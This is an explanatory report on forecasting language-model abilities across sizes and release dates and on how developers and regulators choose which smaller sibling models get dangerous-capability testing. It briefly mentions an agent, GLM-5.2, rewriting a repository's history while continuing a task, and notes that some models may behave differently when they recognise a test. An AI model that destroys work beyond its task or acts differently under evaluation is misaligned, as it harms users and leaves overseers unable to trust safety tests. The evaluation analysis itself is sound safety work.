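5. Vary the reasoning effort, using the same settings for both models. Epoch AI warns that some harnesses set or adjust effort themselves in ways that a tester can't see or correct, so the label on a leaderboard may not describe what the model did. If the larger sibling loses at every setting, its trajectories are worth searching for over-planning, overcommitment or lost state.

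## Predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

Training a large model is expensive, so developers test smaller ones first and extrapolate from the results. This method depends on ability rising with size, which doesn't hold when a smaller model beats its larger sibling. Forecasts based on release dates or computing time rest on other assumptions, so these reversals are weaker evidence against them.

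### Three ways to forecast

The simplest method fits a curve across several sizes of one family. If N is the number of parameters and y is the score, the usual starting point is a straight line in the logarithm of size:

y = a + b ln N

Because scores can't exceed 100%, forecasters often replace the line with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. If b is positive, both the line and the sigmoid always rise, so the forecast for a larger sibling is always higher.

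A second method pools models from many families. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a forecaster can compress a table of scores into one number per model, its first principal component. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this number explained about 80% of the variation in scores. The forecaster then fits a sigmoid that predicts the score on the target benchmark from that number. The method assumes that the target score rises with general ability, but not that general ability rises with size, so it forecasts a low target score for a large model that does badly on the other benchmarks.

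The third method extrapolates a trend over release dates. It assumes that the best available model will keep improving, whether through size, data or better algorithms, and does not predict which sibling will perform better.

### The Ministral forecast

Ministral-3, the family from the AgentFloor benchmark, shows how badly the first method can miss. The 3B model passed 42.7% of runs and the 8B passed 55.2%. The slope of a line through those points is

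b = (55.2 − 42.7) / (ln 8 − ln 3) ≈ 12.7

and the forecast for the 14B model is

55.2 + 12.7 × (ln 14 − ln 8) ≈ 62.3%

A sigmoid fitted to the same points also predicts about 62%. The 14B model scored 18.8%, more than 43 points lower. Chance can't explain a miss that large. The standard error of the miss is about 7.5 points even if repeated runs of the same wording always agree, which would leave only 150 independent results per model.

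Tool-use ability in this family may peak below 14 billion parameters, or a set-up fault may have kept the test from showing the 14B model's full ability.

The second reading is worth checking first because set-up faults often lower a score and rarely raise one. Suppose 5% of model tests have a fault serious enough to cause a collapse like this, and 1% of larger siblings really are this much worse than the next size down. A collapse is then about five times as likely to come from a fault as from a real difference in ability. Both rates are guesses, but real collapses are probably rare. Saxena and colleagues found reversals in only 3.6% of their comparisons, including wins by as few as five questions.

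Elicitation can also change scores by tens of points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use that model.

Using the same harness for every sibling doesn't guarantee that it elicits their abilities equally well. On one AgentFloor task, an explicit instruction to submit a decision fixed Ministral-3 8B's failures but didn't help four other models. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the 8B had made the right tool calls and only failed to submit its answer, while the others failed before they reached that step.

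There is some evidence against a simple format fault in the 14B model. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested every model beforehand and excluded any that could not return tool calls in the required field. The 14B model must have passed, so a format fault would have to be intermittent or appear only in longer exchanges.

Skipping the check would also make the next forecast unreliable, because it depends almost entirely on whether the 14B score is sound. Suppose Mistral made a 24B sibling. Extending the line through the 3B and 8B scores gives a forecast of 69%. The best-fitting line through all three scores gives 24%, and a quadratic curve through all three gives −46%, which is impossible.

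The check that takes the least compute is to rerun only the single-call tasks, using Mistral's recommended template and an uncompressed copy of the weights. If the score recovers, the whole benchmark is worth rerunning before refitting the curve. If it doesn't, the bend in the curve becomes more credible, though different training could still have caused it.

### Forecasts from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict benchmark scores from either training compute or release date. Two methods predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, either the first principal component or an Elo rating based on people's choices between two models' answers. The researchers backtested each method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

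| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute whenever the forecast used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step. The backtest used only 38 models, and some of its test windows were as short as two months.

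The design of these methods leaves them almost unable to detect reversals. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first step only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or lower-compute model had beaten. When compute is the starting point, this excludes any larger model that loses to a smaller one, so the scores used in the fit can only rise with compute.

To predict agents' performance, they used release date and Elo because developers rarely publish training compute. In February 2025, they forecast that the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 in a simple harness, and 87% in the best available one. Gemini 3 Pro, which was available by then, scored 76.4% in the minimal harness that Vals AI used. The simple-harness forecast was about 22 points too low, although the two harnesses differ.

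The longer-range forecast was less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues expected models using a simple harness to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI has already recorded 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. They had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they hadn't included the gains from letting models reason for longer.

Some of their other forecasts were so imprecise that almost any outcome would fit them. For example, they expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

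### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known trend in model ability by release date. It measures the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) expanded the test suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try each new model on a small development set, choose a suitable harness and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a separate test set and fit a logistic curve

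ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Setting p to 0.5 gives a horizon of 2^(α/β). The curve assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer, but assumes nothing about model size. The release date plays no part in the fit. METR uses it only to place each model on the chart, so the rising trend is an observation about successive models.

The trend has sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

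Forecasts based on the older trend were too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours, roughly a working week. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

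METR rarely tests sibling models. The closest to a same-generation pair in its update log to May 2026 is OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which it added on the same day in April 2025. The trend therefore provides almost no evidence about how often smaller siblings beat larger ones.

Individual horizons are also too uncertain to rank close siblings. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often doubles or halves a horizon, and that fitting a different curve could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

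Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models and found another problem. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain. The best current models are far past 30 minutes, but their smallest siblings may not be, so a tenfold gap in horizon between two small models could reflect only a small difference in ability.

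Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the growth rate of time horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied these estimates. A systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line is too high but its slope is unaffected. At the current growth rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

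Even if the growth rate on METR's tasks is sound, a company can't use it to determine how much of its own work a model can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the internal ones.

### Forecasts from computing time

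A forecaster can also hold the model fixed and ask how its score will change if it works for longer. *EdgeBench* (2026), a July study by ByteDance's Seed team, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software engineering, optimisation and formal mathematics. Agents could submit work, get feedback and try again. The researchers fitted each model's average score at time t with a log-sigmoid curve:

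S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises.

Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point. The same type of curve also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, though only two models attempted the longest runs. The close fit is partly expected, because the score is each agent's best so far and can't fall. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

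*EdgeBench* tests computing time, and none of its five models are siblings of different sizes. It also compares models by release date and finds that the speed at which agents learn during a run has doubled about every three months.

In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (September 2026), Zheng, Chen and colleagues also tested computing time, using results for 71 tasks from EdgeBench and a similar benchmark, AutoLab. They summarised each model's scores on 29 other benchmarks as five numbers, then used those to estimate its starting score and its rate of growth separately. After fitting curves to the early part of each run, they predicted later average scores with a typical error of 2.3 points. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.1 points, so the curves helped only modestly.

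Separating a model's starting score from its growth matters for reversals, because a model that starts behind can finish ahead. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores, which then diverged.

Suppose a smaller model scores 50% after two hours and 55% after 12, while its larger sibling goes from 45% to 65% over the same period. If both follow Zheng and colleagues' curve, their scores cross at about 3.6 hours. A benchmark that stops at three hours would therefore show the smaller model ahead, even though the larger one would lead by 10 points at 12 hours.

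Both studies keep each agent's best score, so they can't detect when an agent damages good work by continuing, as GLM-5.2 did when it rewrote a repository's history at maximum effort.

### Why averages rise smoothly while single tasks reverse

Progress on a single task in *EdgeBench* has long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. The average is smooth because these happen at different times on different tasks, and the curve fits better as the number of tasks grows. In Zheng and colleagues' data, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 over the run, while the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%.

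The same thing happens with model size. Suppose a larger model scores 5 points higher than its smaller sibling on average, but the difference varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the larger model does worse on about 43% of tasks. If they are also independent, the standard deviation of the average difference over 134 tasks is 30/√134, or 2.6 points, and the larger model has the lower average score less than 3% of the time.

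That protection disappears when one cause, such as a faulty tool template, affects many tasks. If the changes on any two tasks have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises to 9.8 points, and the average falls about 30% of the time. Ministral-3 14B did worse than the 8B in every tier, so the average over 30 tasks still showed a large drop.

A smooth average is also a poor predictor of performance on any particular task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

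### Why U-shaped curves mislead in both directions

On a U-shaped task, a forecast from small models can be too high or too low, depending on which sizes the forecaster has tested. Suppose four siblings, each four times the size of the last, score 50%, 50%, 30% and 90%. A line through the first two scores gives a forecast of 50% for the third model, 20 points too high. A line through the second and third scores gives a forecast of 10% for the fourth, 80 points too low.

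The second error is easy to make because the forecaster has correctly measured a real decline, one that better elicitation won't remove. Accuracy on the hindsight neglect task fell across several GPT models before GPT-4 got every question right. So even if Ministral-3 14B really is worse than the 8B, a much larger sibling might still do well.

### Which forecasts reversals damage

| Forecast | What varies | Damage from a reversal between siblings |
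|---|---|---|
| One task, across sizes in a family | Size | Severe, because the direction itself may be wrong |
| Average of many tasks, across sizes in a family | Size | Small if the causes differ by task, severe if one cause affects them all |
| One benchmark, from a model's scores on others | General ability | Small, unless the model is weak only on the target |
| Best available model, by release date | Date | Little, because the better sibling sets the record |
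| Later score in a run, from earlier scores | Computing time | None for each model's own forecast, but an early ranking may not last |

Extrapolating from trends over release dates carries some risk, because part of the past improvement came from training larger models. If smaller siblings began to win regularly at the frontier, developers could no longer rely on increasing model size to sustain the trend, and it could slow unless better data or training made up the difference.

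## Safety thresholds and the testing of smaller siblings

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Testing whether a model has reached one is slow and expensive, so lawmakers and companies use quicker indicators to decide which models need thorough testing, including how much computing power went into training and where the model ranks among its siblings. Both indicators can mislead when the smaller sibling is more capable.

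### Training compute in law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce its systemic risks. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

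A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The table applies it to three dense models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training operations | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 trillion | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

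The two larger models could be siblings that fall under different rules in California. A mixture-of-experts model's training compute depends on its active parameters rather than its total parameters, so a smaller sibling can take more compute to train than a larger one. For example, Qwen3.5-27B took more compute than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B if Alibaba trained both on the same data.

Compute is also a poor guide to what specialised training can do. Agents-A1, the 35-billion-parameter agent that outscored trillion-parameter models on several benchmarks, would cross the EU line by this rule only if it had trained on more than about 48 trillion tokens. Distillation makes compute harder to interpret, because some of a small model's ability comes from compute that its developer used on the teacher.

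Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as only a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it has a model to test, and a high threshold spares small companies. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 notes that developers who train at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Both laws also allow for correction. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, and a California State Assembly analysis says that the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators to redefine who the law covers.

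This is a fair defence of using compute to decide which models to examine first. But the approach works only if capable models below the thresholds are caught some other way, and neither threshold by itself requires anyone to test them. Whether small siblings are tested depends mostly on the developers' own policies.

### How developers choose which models to test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all publicly deployed models. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, a new public model gets a separate risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. This test applies to models of any size, but a small model that beat the flagship by a few points might get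 no separate analysis beyond its system card, the safety document published with a release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It defines frontier models as those whose general agentic and reasoning abilities are near or above those of other Google models. A Flash model that outscores Pro on agent benchmarks should therefore count as frontier, however small it is. Google runs a lighter check on later versions of a model, based on size, origin and benchmark scores, to decide whether they need a full assessment. It may do the same for models behind the frontier.

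Much depends on how Google interprets "near", which has no numerical definition. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk objects more generally that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It covers the models that California and EU law define, so it depends on legal compute thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* does not, so a small sibling could fall outside the newer policy and still need testing under the older one. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

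### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) exempts a model from independent external evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For such a model, the provider also does not have to publish summaries of the safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

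The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks and not for biological weapons. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk process, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office.
2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
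3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
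3. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

None of these conditions depends on size, so a smaller sibling is exempt only if its scores qualify. Clearly outscoring its larger sibling on a single relevant benchmark would normally disqualify it. The rule is therefore much safer than assuming that the flagship is the most dangerous model in a family.

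A requirement that covers "all" benchmarks is also hard to meet when measurements are noisy. Suppose a sibling is truly weaker on ten benchmarks, but noise gives it a 10% chance of scoring higher on each. If the errors are independent, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. A provider could solve this by treating larger differences as negligible, but that would let some real reversals through. The Code instead calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error, which protects the public but denies the exemption to more models that deserve it.

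A reference model can also lose its status, for example if better testing shows that it was more dangerous than the provider thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference or put the sibling through the full process. Six months is a long time in this market, where Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash about two months apart.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under lighter safeguards than its larger sibling, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Haiku 4.5 was classified as ASL-2, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* attributes the lower level to the model's limited risk of helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

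Anthropic tested Haiku directly rather than inferring its safety from its size alone, but size did determine how thorough the tests were. Because Haiku belonged to a smaller class of model, Anthropic set out to rule out the need for ASL-3 and used only automated tests. It ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It also skipped the government testing it had arranged for earlier models, because it did not consider Haiku a frontier model.

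The main comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software tasks, average solved | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

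Together, the results support Anthropic's decision reasonably well. Anthropic also tested several versions of Haiku, including some trained only to be helpful, and reported the one that scored highest on most tests. This guards against picking a version that happens to look safe.

A ranking from a single test would still be unreliable, since Haiku was well ahead on one of the two virology tasks and far behind on the other. Haiku also scored higher than its larger ASL-3 sibling, Sonnet 4.5, on one part of a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, by 0.50 to 0.42. Anthropic noted that Haiku still did not pass that part reliably, and the difference may be noise.

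On the software tasks, Haiku scored 13 points below Anthropic's 50% threshold for further concern about autonomy, but this result is less decisive than it looks. There were only 45 tasks, so the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as much as 7 points, which would put the upper end of a 95% interval at about 51%. A better harness could make a bigger difference, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark these tasks come from.

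### Smaller models in 2026

Developers have given smaller models more separate attention in recent releases. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a faster, lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5, has its own system card. In December 2025, Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's safety results for Gemini 3 Flash. It had no newer public flagship to rely on when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing with partners. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* says 3.6 Flash shipped with enhanced safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse.

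The same announcement introduced 3.5 Flash Cyber, the clearest case of a small model that needed special handling. Google built it by fine-tuning 3.5 Flash to find and fix security flaws. It runs in CodeMender, an agent system in which several copies of the model work together on one report. Google says the combination is competitive with leading systems on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Because the model's skills could also help attackers, Google limited access to governments and trusted partners.

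Google based its decision on what the model was trained to do, not its tier. A developer that looked only at size or general benchmarks could have missed the risk. A low price adds to the risk because a user can run more copies. Suppose a small model finds a given flaw 20% of the time, and a model that costs four times as much finds it 40% of the time. A budget that buys 12 attempts with the small model buys three with the large one. If attempts are independent, the small model has a 93% chance of finding the flaw and the large one has a 78% chance, even though the large model would rank higher in a test that gave each a single attempt.

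### The flagship inference

A developer that tests only its largest model may reason that if the flagship is below a threshold, its smaller siblings must be too. That argument needs four premises:

1. The flagship scored below the threshold on a suitable test.
2. The score is close to the best the flagship can do with any setting, tool or harness that users will have.
3. No smaller sibling can do better than the flagship on the dangerous tasks.
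4. Neither the siblings nor their tools will improve significantly after the test.

A true reversal makes the third premise false even if the flagship is better on average, because the premise concerns the dangerous tasks, not general ability. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over 3.5 Flash on reasoning questions would be little evidence of which was better at a long cyberattack.

An apparent reversal may instead make the second premise false. If Ministral-3 14B scored below the 8B because of a faulty tool template, the larger model may well be more capable, and the third premise could still be true. But the 14B's low score would understate what the model can do, so it would be useless as evidence of safety.

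The fourth premise fails if a smaller sibling receives later training that the flagship lacked, as Gemini 3 Flash reportedly did. All four premises also depend on test scores reflecting behaviour in use, but some models may act differently when they recognise a test.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. Its flagship model scores 45% at maximum reasoning effort and 52% at high effort, and the flagship's smaller sibling scores 54%.

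| What the developer tests | Highest score | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship at maximum effort | 45% | No |
| Flagship at maximum and high effort | 52% | Yes |
| Flagship at maximum effort, and the sibling | 54% | Yes |

With the first choice, the developer misses both threshold crossings and releases two models without the safeguards its own policy requires. Maximum effort sounds like the hardest test of what a model can do, but real models sometimes perform best below their highest effort setting, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on Vending-Bench 2.

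Testing the flagship at the high setting as well shows that it crosses the threshold. The developer may then apply safeguards to the whole model family, including the sibling, but if it applies them only to the flagship, the public gets the more capable and cheaper sibling without them. If the flagship had scored 45% at every setting, no amount of testing it would have shown that the sibling crosses the threshold.

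The number of tasks also matters. If the sibling's true success rate is 54%, it will score below 50% on a 100-task test about 21% of the time. With 400 tasks, the risk falls to about 5%.

### Remedies and their costs

The surest remedy is to test every sibling, because the developer no longer needs the third premise. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so testing four siblings one after another could take 80, though some of that time goes into designing and debugging tests that the developer can reuse. A faster approach is to run automated tests on every sibling and save the full assessment for the highest scorer. If the automated tests took two days per model, the total would be 28 days. This works only if the automated tests rank the models correctly for the danger in question, and Haiku 4.5's two virology results show how easily the ranking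 could be wrong.

Taking the highest score across settings addresses the second premise. Samwald and colleagues require something close to this, asking developers to vary the model's computing power, tools and harness during testing, and to match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. Testing five effort settings instead of one takes five times as many runs and produces more false alarms. Suppose a model's true success rate is 47% at all five settings and each test has 400 tasks. A single test would show a score of 50% or more about 12% of the time. At least one of the five tests would do so about 46% of the time if their errors were independent, but less often in practice because the settings share the same tasks. Repeating the test at the highest-scoring setting would expose many of the false alarms.

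A safety margin can cover some errors without extra testing. In the example, a developer that acted at 40% instead of 50% would have caught the flagship on its first score. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, mainly to allow for progress before the next assessment. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

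It is difficult to decide how wide the margin should be. Ten points would cover the nine-point difference between the flagship's first score and its sibling's, but not a 36-point gap like Ministral's. A margin wide enough for that would put safeguards on many harmless models, denying users legitimate help and costing the developer money. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in scale, which the company later dropped. In a 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) said that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that reversals call into question.

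Retesting after further training addresses the fourth premise. It matters more now that developers can improve a model without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives this change as a reason for using tests that the company can run often. Google DeepMind's policy calls for a light check after post-training runs and a full assessment if the gain is large enough to undermine the earlier safety case. Light checks take few resources, but a general benchmark may barely reflect a narrow gain such as the one Google sought with Flash Cyber. A model fine-tuned for a dangerous field should therefore be tested in that field, regardless of its general scores.

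### How often flagship testing would fail

The best argument for testing only the flagship is that it is usually the most capable sibling. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least as high as its smaller siblings whenever they ran at the same effort setting, and Saxena and colleagues found few cases of a smaller sibling beating a larger one on image questions. A developer with limited time will usually learn more by testing the flagship for a second week than by spending that week on its weakest sibling.

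A low rate of reversals is less reassuring when models are tested for several kinds of danger, because each test is another chance that the smaller model outscores the larger one. But most reversals would do no harm, because a reversal matters only when the safety threshold lies between the two models' scores.

This suggests that developers should test a smaller sibling more thoroughly when the flagship scores close to the safety threshold. If a well-tested flagship scores 10% against a threshold of 50%, a smaller sibling would have to beat it by 40 percentage points to cross the threshold, so light testing of the sibling is probably enough. If the flagship scores 45%, an ordinary difference in training or settings could put the sibling over the threshold, so the developer should test it fully. Specialised models need their own tests in either case.

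When the flagship has already crossed a safety threshold, its score can't justify lighter safeguards for a smaller sibling. The developer can apply the flagship's safeguards to the whole family or test the sibling directly, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5. The direct test has to be good enough to justify lighter safeguards by itself, so it is hard to defend testing smaller models less thoroughly because they are small.
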